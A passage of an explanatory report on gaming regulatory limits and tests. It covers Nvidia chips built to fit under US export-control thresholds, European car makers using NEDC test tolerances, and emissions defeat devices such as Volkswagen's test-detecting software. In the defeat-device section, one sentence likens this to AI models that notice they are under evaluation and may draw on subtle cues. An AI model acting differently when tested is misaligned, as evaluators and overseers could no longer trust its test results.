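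Data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips share less, and the H800's arithmetic speed had not been reduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then, the bureau had concluded that some chips the 2022 limits did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as chips they did.

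### Performance density and the second round of chips

That conclusion appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the bureau dropped the transfer rate as a criterion. A performance of 4,800, now called total processing performance, was enough on its own to require a licence. This brought both the A800 and the H800 under the licence requirement.

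The bureau also expected buyers to combine many smaller chips to get the same computing power, so it added a threshold for performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a total processing performance of 1,600 or more also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Cutting a powerful chip into quarters would not change its density, so each quarter would still need a licence unless its performance was below 1,600.

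Below this main tier, the bureau created a second one for chips that a well-funded buyer could still use for large-scale training. It covered chips with performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with performance of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could ship these to China under a licence exception if they notified the bureau in advance. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt from both tiers if their performance was under 4,800.

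The table shows where Nvidia's main chips fell under each rule. Density is rounded, and the link speed is in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Performance | Density | Link speed | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
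| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | No | Yes, or advance notice |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 64 | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, but its performance exceeded the 4,800 threshold. For China, Nvidia made the 4090 D, which has 11% less performance. Its performance density is still well above 5.92, so it would have needed a licence if it were a data-centre chip. Nvidia relied on the exemption for chips not designed for data centres.

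Nvidia's H20 data-centre chip stayed out of even the lower tier, with a performance of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of 2.9, under 3.2. Two less powerful data-centre chips that Nvidia prepared for China at the same time were similarly close to the limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a performance of 1,544 against a limit of 1,600. The 2023 rule did not limit transfer rate, so Nvidia restored the H100's full link speed of 900 in the H20.

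### Do these chips defeat the rule?

Many people think a chip designed to fall just under a limit defeats the limit's purpose. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit and it still enabled China to do AI, she would restrict its export the next day.

But some products will fall just below any limit. If a regulator sets the limit where it believes the danger begins, a weaker chip under it is a success, as is a diesel that really emits 79 milligrams per kilometre. The test is whether the manufacturer cut what the limit was meant to restrict. The Japanese car maker that added weight had cut nothing the government wanted to reduce. Nvidia's chips differ a good deal by that test.

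The criticism is fair for the A800 and H800. Nvidia reduced the speed at which the chips exchange data, which engineers could most easily do without, and kept the computing power, which mattered more for training. The fault was mainly in the bureau's rule, which restricted only chips that reached both thresholds, so lowering either quantity was enough to avoid it.

The case of the 4090 D is less clear. Its 11% cut makes little difference to anyone who uses the card for AI. But the bureau had deliberately exempted gaming cards under 4,800, so it had already accepted that cards like this would reach China. The risk is that the exemption depends on how a card is "designed or marketed", and a buyer can still put a gaming card in a data centre.

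For training, the H20 is close to what a well-placed limit should produce. It has 15% of the H100's performance on the same amount of silicon, so matching one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, which together draw almost four times as much power. Using a full-sized chip to do a fraction of the work resembles the waste in Japan, but this rule was meant to make computing power expensive for Chinese buyers.

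The H20 was much better at running trained models. That often depends less on arithmetic speed than on how quickly a chip can read its memory, which neither rule limited. The H20 reads at about 4 terabytes per second, and the standard H100 at about 3.35. As developers began to use far more computing power to run models, the 2023 measures became a poorer guide to a chip's usefulness. The American driving cycle lost validity in much the same way when manufacturers fitted catalysts.

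In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had designed the H20 around the old threshold, and the chip's specifications in effect became the new one. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell. A strict response like this keeps useful chips out of China, but it also removes the certainty that companies want from a numerical threshold.

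In the summer of 2025 the government changed course and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licences case by case for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which it would normally have refused before. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic performance and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well below both limits, so a designer could make a considerably stronger chip that still qualifies. The new limits came from a change in policy on what China should be able to buy, not from a finding that a chip with three times the old limit's performance was harmless. The bureau had, however, finally included memory speed in a published threshold.

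### From the chip to its user

Buyers can get around a limit on chips without a redesign, by using more of the weaker ones or by using the stronger ones in another country. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule addressed both by capping the total processing performance that most countries could import at about 790 million over three years, equivalent to some 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the administration has since formally repealed it.

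Another rule from that month dealt with companies that misdescribe their chips to the factories that make them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau had to correct its entry for AI chips a month after issuing the rule. Under the rule, a factory must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless it has good evidence otherwise, such as an approved designer or a confirmed count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor count is a cruder proxy than processing performance, but it is harder for a designer to misstate to the factory.

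The bureau also confirmed on May 31, 2026 that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap, but if they did, Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence for about 18 months.

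Chinese companies could also rent time on chips that they could not legally buy, as long as the chips were abroad. The bureau had noted in 2023 that they were using data centres outside China. It responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying customers with American headquarters. It also narrows the ways a factory can overcome the presumption from 2025.

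An official can check a chip's performance and density from its specifications before it leaves the factory, but a data centre can take on a Chinese customer long after the chips have arrived.

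## Using the tolerances of a test: European fuel consumption ratings before 2017

European car makers could lower a car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure without changing the car they sold, whereas when Nvidia lowered a chip's specifications to fit under an export limit, its customers received a weaker chip. The car makers used test flexibility, the latitude that a test procedure leaves to whoever carries it out. Most of this was legal, unlike using a defeat device.

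European regulators did not originally design the NEDC to measure fuel use or CO2 (International Council on Clean Transportation [ICCT], 2013). For years the result mainly informed buyers, through labels and advertisements. Governments then began to base fines and taxes on it. The EU announced a limit on each manufacturer's average CO2 in 2007, adopted it in 2009 and first enforced it in 2012. France and Spain based car taxes on the same figure from 2008, Germany from 2009 and the Netherlands from 2010. No manufacturer met the EU limit when it was announced, and *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) puts the average fine for leaving the cars unchanged at €1,250 per vehicle.

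### From the test track to the rating

A manufacturer needed two tests to get a CO2 figure. The first measured the car's road load, the force that resists its motion, which comes mainly from air drag and the rolling resistance of the tyres. The second ran the car on laboratory rollers. Because the car was not moving through air, the technician used the road load to set how much resistance the rollers supplied at each speed.

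Manufacturers usually measured the resistance from air and tyres with a coast-down test. A driver takes the car to about 130 kilometres per hour on a test track, shifts into neutral and lets it slow down while instruments record the time. In *Road load determination of passenger cars*, a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Kadijk and Ligterink (2012) give the example of a 1,700-kilogram car that took 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 kilometres per hour. It lost 0.158 megajoules of kinetic energy, so air and tyres were absorbing almost 19 kilowatts. Slowing from 25 to 15 kilometres per hour took 35 seconds, and they absorbed only 0.74 kilowatts.

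The engineers then fit a curve to the results:

F = a + b × v + c × v²

F is the resisting force in newtons and v is the speed in kilometres per hour. In the example, a is 114, b is 0.386 and c is 0.0281. The constant a mostly reflects rolling resistance, and c mostly reflects air drag. The force is 133 newtons at 20 kilometres per hour and 563 at 120.

For the second test, the technician uses these three numbers and the car's mass to set the rollers, and a driver follows the NEDC while instruments collect the exhaust. Fuel consumption is calculated from the carbon in the exhaust.

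A car that takes longer to slow down on the track gets lower road-load values, so its engine does less work in the laboratory test. Kadijk and Ligterink estimate that road load accounts for about 63% of a car's fuel use in the NEDC, acceleration for 25% and idling for 12%. Manufacturers rarely repeated the coast-down test while a model was in production, so one favourable result could lower the fuel consumption rating of every car of that model.

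### Room for manoeuvre on the track

The rules did not expressly forbid manufacturers from modifying the test car. According to press and industry accounts cited by Reynaert and Sallee, manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. Kadijk and Ligterink list subtler preparations, such as hard tyres with little tread, carefully aligned wheels and very low-friction bearings. One car they tested had tyres 195 millimetres wide, but the manufacturer had used 185-millimetre tyres for the official test.

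The day and place of a coast-down also affected the result. Manufacturers ran most coast-downs at 25 to 35°C because warm air is thinner, though they had to correct the result to standard conditions. The rules required runs in two opposite directions, which cancels out the wind. Kadijk and Ligterink wanted the rules to also require one run uphill and the other downhill.

Weight affects both the road load test and the fuel consumption test. Adding 201 kilograms to one saloon, about 13% of its mass, raised its road load at 80 kilometres per hour by 5% and was expected to raise its fuel consumption in the official test by about 5%.

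### Room for manoeuvre in the laboratory

The technicians could set the rollers up to 5% away from the track result at most speeds, and up to 10% away below 30 kilometres per hour. The driver could stray slightly from the speed schedule. A room near the top of the permitted temperature range lowered measured fuel consumption, since a warm engine has less friction. A fully charged battery also lowered it, because a car that draws on its battery burns less fuel to generate electricity, and the NEDC did not correct for this. The manufacturer could also declare a value up to 4% below the measured one.

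Most of these choices could only lower the figure, since a manufacturer had no reason to use them to raise it. The European Commission's scientific advisers, in SAM (2016), listed 15 differences between the NEDC procedure and its planned replacement. They expected 11 of these to raise measured CO2 and one to lower it. They called the choices made in measuring road load the most important single source of uncertainty in the official figures.

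### What the latitude was worth

Kadijk and Ligterink measured the road load of eight cars, most of them from a rental fleet, in ordinary condition and with the tyre pressures recommended to drivers. They took five of them into the laboratory:

| Test of the five cars | CO2 compared with the manufacturer's figure |
|---|---|
| NEDC with the manufacturer's road-load values | 12% higher on average (8 to 14%) |
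| NEDC with the measured road-load values | 23% higher on average (19 to 28%) |

A car with an official figure of 130 grams per kilometre would therefore emit about 160 in an ordinary NEDC test. The latitude in the coast-down and the latitude in the laboratory test contributed about equally to the difference. TNO (2016) reports a similar result for the laboratory part in later tests on more recent cars. Independent NEDC runs generally came out about 20 grams per kilometre above the official figure, before any allowance for the coast-down.

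Two models from the first study show growing use of the latitude in track tests. Kadijk and Ligterink tested a version of each from 2008 or 2009 and another from 2012. The first model's official road load fell by 18% between versions, but its measured resistance at 80 kilometres per hour fell by only 7%. The second model's official road load fell by 6%, while its measured resistance rose by 10%. Some of this may reflect other differences, since the older version of the first model was a saloon and the newer one was an estate, which was tested at 3°C on fairly new tyres.

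ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road-load parameters in EU vehicle efficiency testing* (2016) gives a smaller estimate from a larger sample, comparing official road loads with independent measurements for 19 models. The independent value was higher for all 19, and using it raised the CO2 figure by 0.7% to 14.5%, with an average of 7.2%. The sample was limited because manufacturers' coast-down results were confidential in the EU. The French and German authorities supplied data, but those of Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and the UK declined or did not answer.

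The ICCT also found that, for the models in its sample sold in the United States, using independent road-load values instead of the official American ones raised CO2 emissions by only 1.8%. The EPA publishes every road-load value, retests cars itself and has fined manufacturers for unrealistic values. This comparison is stronger evidence than a gap between laboratory and road, because differences in weather, traffic or driving style cannot explain the result.

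### Why a binding standard makes gaming pay

Reynaert and Sallee describe the manufacturer's choice with a simple model. A car's true fuel consumption is x and the amount of gaming is g, so the official rating is m = x − g. The standard requires m ≤ σ. If a car really uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres and σ is 5, the manufacturer can cut x by a litre, raise g by a litre, or do some of each. Neither the regulator nor the buyer observes x directly.

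Reducing a car's actual fuel consumption adds to the cost of building every car. Gaming the test is mostly a fixed cost, because engineers prepare one test car however many the company sells. Suppose a manufacturer can lower a model's rating by half a litre per 100 km either by fitting €200 of better parts to each car or by spending €3 million on work on the test. If it sells 200,000 cars, the better parts cost €40 million, while the work on the test still costs €3 million but doesn't reduce actual consumption.

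In the model, one more unit of gaming brings the manufacturer this benefit:

λD + (1 − α) × β × (p − c + λ) × |D′|

D is the number of cars sold, p the price and c the cost of building one. |D′| is the number of extra sales for each euro by which the car seems cheaper to own. β is the lifetime cost to the buyer of one more unit of fuel consumption. α is the share of gaming that buyers see through, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. λ is what the manufacturer would save per car if the regulator loosened the standard by one unit.

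The second term is the profit from buyers who believe the rating, and it exists even without regulation. The first term appears only when the standard binds, meaning the manufacturer would otherwise have chosen a higher x. It applies to every car sold, even if no buyer believes the rating. Gaming becomes more profitable as λ rises.

Competition increases the pressure to game the test. Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 with a standard that required a 5% cut in fuel consumption and allowed 5% gaming. A company that gamed alone raised its profits by 20% without a standard and by 38% with one. A company that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 10% without a standard and 16% with one.

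### Why buyers may gain

Gaming the test harms buyers in two ways when there is no standard. Some choose the wrong car, or buy one they would not have bought, because they underestimate the fuel bill. The manufacturer can also charge more for a car that seems economical.

A binding standard can reverse the effect on price. Suppose that using one more litre per 100 kilometres costs a buyer €2,000 in fuel over the car's life, and that the standard is so strict that cutting consumption by the last litre costs the manufacturer €3,500 per car. If the manufacturer games the test instead of making that cut, it saves €3,500. If it passes on 80% of the saving, the price falls by €2,800 and the buyer is €800 better off after paying for the extra fuel. In the simulations, buyers still made some bad choices, but these cost them much less than they saved from lower prices.

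When buyers were completely fooled, 5% gaming cost the average household €24 if there was no standard. Under the 5% standard, the average household gained €215, because lower prices saved it €232 and bad choices cost it €17. Emissions per car were about 6% higher than under honest compliance, and more cars were sold. The €215 excludes climate damage, since Reynaert and Sallee count only buyers' private gains and losses.

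The result depends on the standard making buyers worse off when manufacturers don't game it. In most of the simulations, manufacturers comply by raising the prices of cars that use more fuel so that customers choose economical ones, which raises the median price by €1,860. Reynaert and Sallee also tried engineers' estimates used in an EU study, in which fuel-saving technology costs less than the fuel it saves. With those estimates, a standard without gaming benefits buyers, and gaming costs them €375 per household. Whether European buyers gained from gaming therefore depends on how much it costs to save fuel, a long-running dispute that the fuel data cannot settle.

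A fuel tax would avoid much of the problem, because drivers pay it on every litre they burn, whatever the car's rating.

### What Dutch fuel cards recorded

To find out how much gaming there was, Reynaert and Sallee used records from Travelcard, a Dutch company whose cards employees use to buy fuel for company cars. The driver enters the car's mileage at the pump, so two successive visits show how much fuel the car used over a known distance. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers between January 2004 and May 2015, covering more than 2,500 types of car. For each result, they calculated the real-world gap, which is the percentage by which real consumption exceeds the car's official rating.

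Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2006 to under 4 for those released in 2014. Consumption on the road fell much less, to 5.9. The gap between the two was about 12% for the oldest cars in the sample, and the table shows its later rise in percentage points.

| Year of the car's release | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
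| No adjustments | 5 | 7 | 19 | 23 | 35 | 43 |
| Adjusted for model, fuel type, distance driven and date | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 29 | 41 |
| Also adjusted for the car's age | 0 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 22 | 34 |

The last row is zero for 2005, on the assumption that the gap did not change before 2006, but it still shows a large rise. In every row, the largest annual increase came in 2012, the first year the EU enforced its standard. The gap rose for all ten of the best-represented brands, and it did not come to vary more between cars within each year. This fits a standard based on a company's average, which gives the company a reason to lower every car's rating.

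Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false. At $40 per ton of CO2, they value the missing savings at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

These figures come from the 2019 manuscript of Reynaert and Sallee (2021), whose published abstract reports the same central findings. An earlier draft, *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016), reported a gap that rose from 5% to more than 40% by 2014 and estimated that 75% of the improvement was false. It also gave a different reason why gaming had been modest before the standard. In the draft, buyers eventually find out and desert companies that game the test, which keeps manufacturers honest until a standard gives buyers a stake in the gaming too. The later version drops this argument and allows that the gap in the early years may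 reflect some gaming or simply a test that never matched Dutch driving. The estimated gain to buyers from gaming under a standard was €500 per car in the draft and €215 per household in the later version, so the two amounts are not directly comparable.

Company cars are not typical because their drivers rarely pay for the fuel. This affects the size of the gap more than its growth, provided that company drivers' habits did not change relative to everyone else's. Díaz and colleagues found a similar trend in Germany using Spritmonitor.de, a website where motorists log their own fuel use. The gap there was 4% for cars registered in 2001 and peaked at about 37% for those registered in 2016. The campaign group Transport & Environment gives a rise from 9% to 42%, which is five points higher at both ends but the same 33-point increase.

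### How much of the gap was gaming?

Manufacturers could correctly reply that no laboratory test reproduces winter, wind, motorway speeds or a loaded boot, and that the NEDC left out air conditioning. In the Travelcard data, the gap had been 10 to 15% since the first reports in the 1990s, long before manufacturers could be fined over the official figure.

TNO and the ICCT tried to divide the gap among its causes for the European Commission. Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions*, attribute it to four factors of similar size:

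- weather, driving and vehicle weight that differ from the test;
- things the test leaves out, such as air conditioning;
- testing that manufacturers optimised within the permitted tolerances;
- technology that works better in the NEDC than on the road.

The average gap in the Dutch data was about 40% in 2014, so each factor accounts for roughly ten percentage points. Ligterink and colleagues found that only the last two had grown since 2007. Air conditioning had a small effect in two independent datasets, and the weather had not changed much.

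Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car stands still, are the clearest example of the last factor. The car is stationary for 27% of the NEDC, and Kadijk and Ligterink estimate that idling uses 12% of the fuel, so a perfect system would take 12% off the rating. A commuter in heavy traffic might save as much, but someone who drives mostly on motorways saves almost nothing. Small engines have a similar advantage at the NEDC's gentle speeds. Cars with these features do use less fuel for some drivers, so the gap between their ratings and their real-world consumption is only partly gaming. Reynaert and Sallee count the whole rise in the gap as gaming, which they define to include fitting technology that does especially well in the test. Their 65% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the effect of test preparation. An earlier TNO study for the Commission was more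 cautious. It attributed about a third of a decade's official CO2 reduction, or 9 grams per kilometre, to the use of flexibilities in the test procedures, according to Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*.

The estimates are hard to reconcile. The ICCT's 7.2% for road load was nearly a third of the gap for cars of 2010, which puts that gap a little above 22%. Kadijk and Ligterink's 23% for five cars of about the same age would account for all of it, leaving nothing for winter or air conditioning. Their sample was small, but Ligterink and colleagues offer another explanation. The NEDC's cold start, idling and low speeds raise emissions per kilometre, which partly offsets what the test leaves out. They call the small gap of earlier years accidental. If errors in a test offset each other, the separate causes can add up to more than the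 total gap.

Part of the rise also comes from expressing the gap as a percentage of a falling rating. A car rated at 6.2 litres with a 15% gap burns about 0.9 litres more than its rating. If lights, air conditioning and cold weather always added 0.9 litres, the gap would rise to about 23% once the rating fell to 4 litres, even without gaming. But by 2014 the difference between road and rating had reached about 2 litres, and Reynaert and Sallee found the same upward trend when they measured the gap in litres.

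Causes that stayed the same therefore cannot explain why the gap grew. Dutch winters can explain why it was 12%, but not why it passed 40%. Drivers might have changed, but Reynaert and Sallee compared old and new cars on the road in the same month and still found the rise. If people had driven more carelessly as fuel became cheaper per kilometre, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, and it did not. Cars approved under the test that replaced the NEDC had a gap of only about 8% in 2018, and drivers and weather cannot have changed enough in two years to explain that drop. The gap for cars approved under the new test has since widened.

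Timing cannot separate the effect of specially preparing test cars from the effect of stop-start systems, because both became more valuable in the same years. Independent laboratory tests are better for that because they run the NEDC on the same kind of car without the preparation. Timing also cannot show whether the EU standard or the national taxes mattered more. Governments introduced the taxes within about three years of each other, and the EU standard gave every large manufacturer much the same incentive, so there was no unaffected group of car makers for comparison.

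## Products that recognise the test: emissions defeat devices

A car with a defeat device works differently on the road than in the laboratory. When a manufacturer merely prepared its test car carefully, the cars it sold still worked much the same in both places. The engine control unit, the computer that decides when and how much fuel to inject, already reads the speed, running time, air pressure and several temperatures to run the engine. Those readings are enough to distinguish an official test from ordinary driving.

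The test is easy to recognise because regulators made it public and repeatable. The driver follows a published speed schedule at a known temperature, without steering, for a known number of seconds.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues divide a defeat device into two parts. One monitors the car's readings for signs that rule out a test, and the other changes how the engine runs once those signs appear. The monitor can be quite crude as long as it errs towards assuming a test, because mistaking a test for an ordinary journey may make the car fail, while the opposite mistake only uses a little more fuel. So the software starts in clean mode and leaves it only when something happens that no test includes. A clock and an odometer are nearly enough to detect this, whereas AI models that notice they are under evaluation may draw on subtle cues.

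### What American law prohibits

The definition in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, from the online edition of the US federal code, builds on a wider category called the auxiliary emission control device. This is any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or gear, in order to alter how the emission controls work. It counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". There are four exceptions:

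- The federal test substantially includes those conditions, so the official result already reflects the effect.
- The manufacturer needs the device to protect the vehicle against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device is only for emergency vehicles, such as ambulances, and prevents a loss of power.

This version covers heavy vehicles. The one for cars is almost identical, and Contag and colleagues describe the European definition as very similar.

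The definition does not require intent or recognition of a test, so a device that responds to cold weather can be illegal, and so can one that an engineer added to fix a fault. American manufacturers must describe their auxiliary devices when they apply for a certificate, and the regulator uses these descriptions to look for defeat devices. That screening depends on the manufacturer's honesty, or at least on how it interprets the rules.

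### Cadillacs and truck engines

In 1991 General Motors redesigned a computer chip for its Cadillacs because customers had complained of stalling. The new chip made the engine burn extra fuel whenever the climate control was on. The official test ran with the air conditioning off, so the cars passed. With it on, they emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, against a limit of 3.4, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995). The settlement covered 470,000 cars and included an $11 million fine and a recall.

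GM argued in the trade publication WardsAuto that the cars met every standard on the official test and that burning extra fuel under load was common engineering practice. It called the case a difference of opinion over emissions outside the test. The government thought the engine should burn extra fuel only when the air conditioning compressor was working, but the chip added it whenever the climate control was on, even for heating. GM's account of the stalling may well be true, but it would not justify the extra fuel when the compressor was off.

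The truck engine case was much larger. The Justice Department alleged in *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) that seven manufacturers, with 95% of the American market, had sold some 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. The engines passed the 20-minute federal test but emitted up to three times the nitrogen oxide (NOx) limit on the highway. The department estimated the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, about 6% of all NOx from American cars, trucks and industry.

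The software changed the timing of fuel injection. According to *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*, a 2002 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the settlement's terms, the engines allegedly used a timing on the highway that saved fuel but produced more NOx, and kept the cleaner timing in the federal test. Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, told reporters that the manufacturers had programmed an engine so that "it knew when it was being tested", as Transport Topics reported in *EPA Fines Engine Makers*.

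The manufacturers denied breaking the law, arguing that the rules did not clearly forbid their timing strategies, and settled without admitting liability. A writer in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking later blamed the EPA's "crude testing procedures", which dated from the days of mechanical fuel injection. The test was a poor match for electronic engines, but that does not explain why, as the government alleged, the manufacturers failed to disclose the change in timing.

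The court's opinion also indicates what the software was worth. The settlement required the manufacturers to meet a limit of 2.5 grams per unit of engine work by October 2002, 15 months before the law did. When the EPA first estimated the cost of moving from the existing limit of 4 grams to 2.5, it expected no lasting increase in fuel use. In practice the engines emitted about 6 grams, and the EPA later estimated that moving from 6 to 2.5 would raise fuel use by 2.5%, or $3,620 over an average engine's life. If only one manufacturer had given up the software, its engines would have used more fuel than its rivals' engines. This helps explain why the practice could spread through nearly the whole industry, and why the settlement gave all the companies the same deadline.

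### How Volkswagen's software worked

Contag and colleagues studied a diesel engine control unit made by the German supplier Bosch, without help from Bosch or Volkswagen. They used its firmware, the software stored in the unit, and internal Bosch documents traded online by car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but the key parts they checked matched the firmware. One of the researchers, Felix Domke, had already examined his own Volkswagen Sharan with the help of a similar control unit that he bought on eBay for about €150. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), Domke describes running the car through the European test cycle on rollers. As soon as the car stopped following the cycle, it injected less urea, a fluid that helps the exhaust system remove NOx.

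The software stored its result in a single signal, which Bosch's documents call the "acoustic condition". A value of 1 meant test mode and 0 meant normal driving.

1. When the engine started, the software set the signal to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, which corresponds to an altitude of about 2,000 metres. Almost every journey met these conditions, so nearly every journey began in test mode.

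2. As the car moved, the software tracked the time since it first exceeded a set speed and the distance it had covered. For each stored profile, it looked up the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test could have covered by then.

3. If the distance fell outside that range even once, the software ruled out the profile until the next start. The European cycle, for example, covers about 4 kilometres in its first 13 minutes. A driver who had gone 8 kilometres on a fast road by then would have left any narrow profile built around it.

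4. Once the software had ruled out every profile, it set the signal to 0, and the engine switched to its settings for normal driving. Too many engine revolutions, or too long since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a set point, had the same effect.

Bosch's documents from 2005 and 2006 contain no profiles. The first five appear in May 2007, and there were seven by January 2009 and ten in later firmware. The last three had an extra check that ruled out the profile if the driver held the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for a second. They needed this check because they were so broad that one of them matched ten official test cycles, and many ordinary journeys would also have fitted it. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four pieces of firmware for the Passat, apparently released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating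 the company.

The signal also came to affect more engine functions. In 2005 it affected little beyond fuel injection, and its name suggests that Bosch introduced it to manage engine noise. By 2009 it could alter nine functions, including exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation cuts NOx but produces more soot, which the particulate filter must catch. New York's attorney general alleged that at normal load Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles, while the law required 120,000. Recirculating less gas on the road protected the filter but increased NOx.

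To find out how widespread the software was, the researchers wrote a program that searches firmware for pairs of stored curves used as upper and lower limits, and compares them with published test cycles. It found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 firmware images. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of the 406. In the other 73, no journey could match the stored values, which in effect turned the check off. In at least 247 images, the signal from the check also changed the settings for exhaust recirculation, which is stronger evidence of higher emissions than the presence of the curves alone. The sample came from enthusiasts' websites and Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, so it does not show what share of cars had the software.

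The program analysed each image in less than two minutes on average, but it can find only devices of this kind. The researchers had to search by hand to find a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, which has a catalyst that stores NOx and must regularly purge itself, a process that uses fuel. The car's software contained one set of purging rules for "homologation", the official approval of the car, and another for "real driving". The first set stopped working 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about seven minutes after the European test would have ended. In a narrow sense, a timer does not detect a laboratory test, and Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting one.

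### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's troubles started with a study for which the ICCT, a research group that studies transport emissions, paid West Virginia University (WVU) about $69,000 to test three cars. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesels could meet the stricter American NOx limits, according to *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019), a presentation by one of the engineers who did the work.

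*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) covers three vehicles, labelled A, B and C. Thiruvengadam later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta stored NOx in a catalyst, and the other two treated it with urea. The team put a portable emissions measurement system in each vehicle and drove it on up to five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

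| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the American limit |
|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 |
| Passat | 5 to 20; about 6 on the long trip |
| BMW X5 | at or below the limit, except about 10 on the mountain road |

California's certification laboratory also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test. The Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat a little over a third. On that test, the portable equipment and the laboratory's instruments gave NOx readings for the Passat within about a fifth of each other, so measurement error could not explain a twentyfold excess. Cold starts produce much of the NOx in the official test, but they could not explain the excess either, because the team began every route with a warm engine.

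All three cars emitted the most on the mountain road, and the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. The BMW was a useful comparison because it had the same type of urea system as the Passat and was tested on some of the same routes. Thompson and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference between the two cars, including a catalyst that was too small for the Passat and a dosing strategy meant to make its urea last longer.

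The researchers did not suggest that the cars had a defeat device. None of the cars had registered a fault, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended. Thiruvengadam stresses that the team never found a defeat device and that data from three cars could not have identified one. The study found a discrepancy that the usual explanations did not fit, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then had to find the cause.

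The university submitted its report in May 2014. In an internal email that Thiruvengadam quotes, Oliver Schmidt, who handled American environmental compliance for Volkswagen, wrote, "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is." The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the regulators kept asking for an explanation. Sixteen months after the report, on September 3, 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, all three generations of the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

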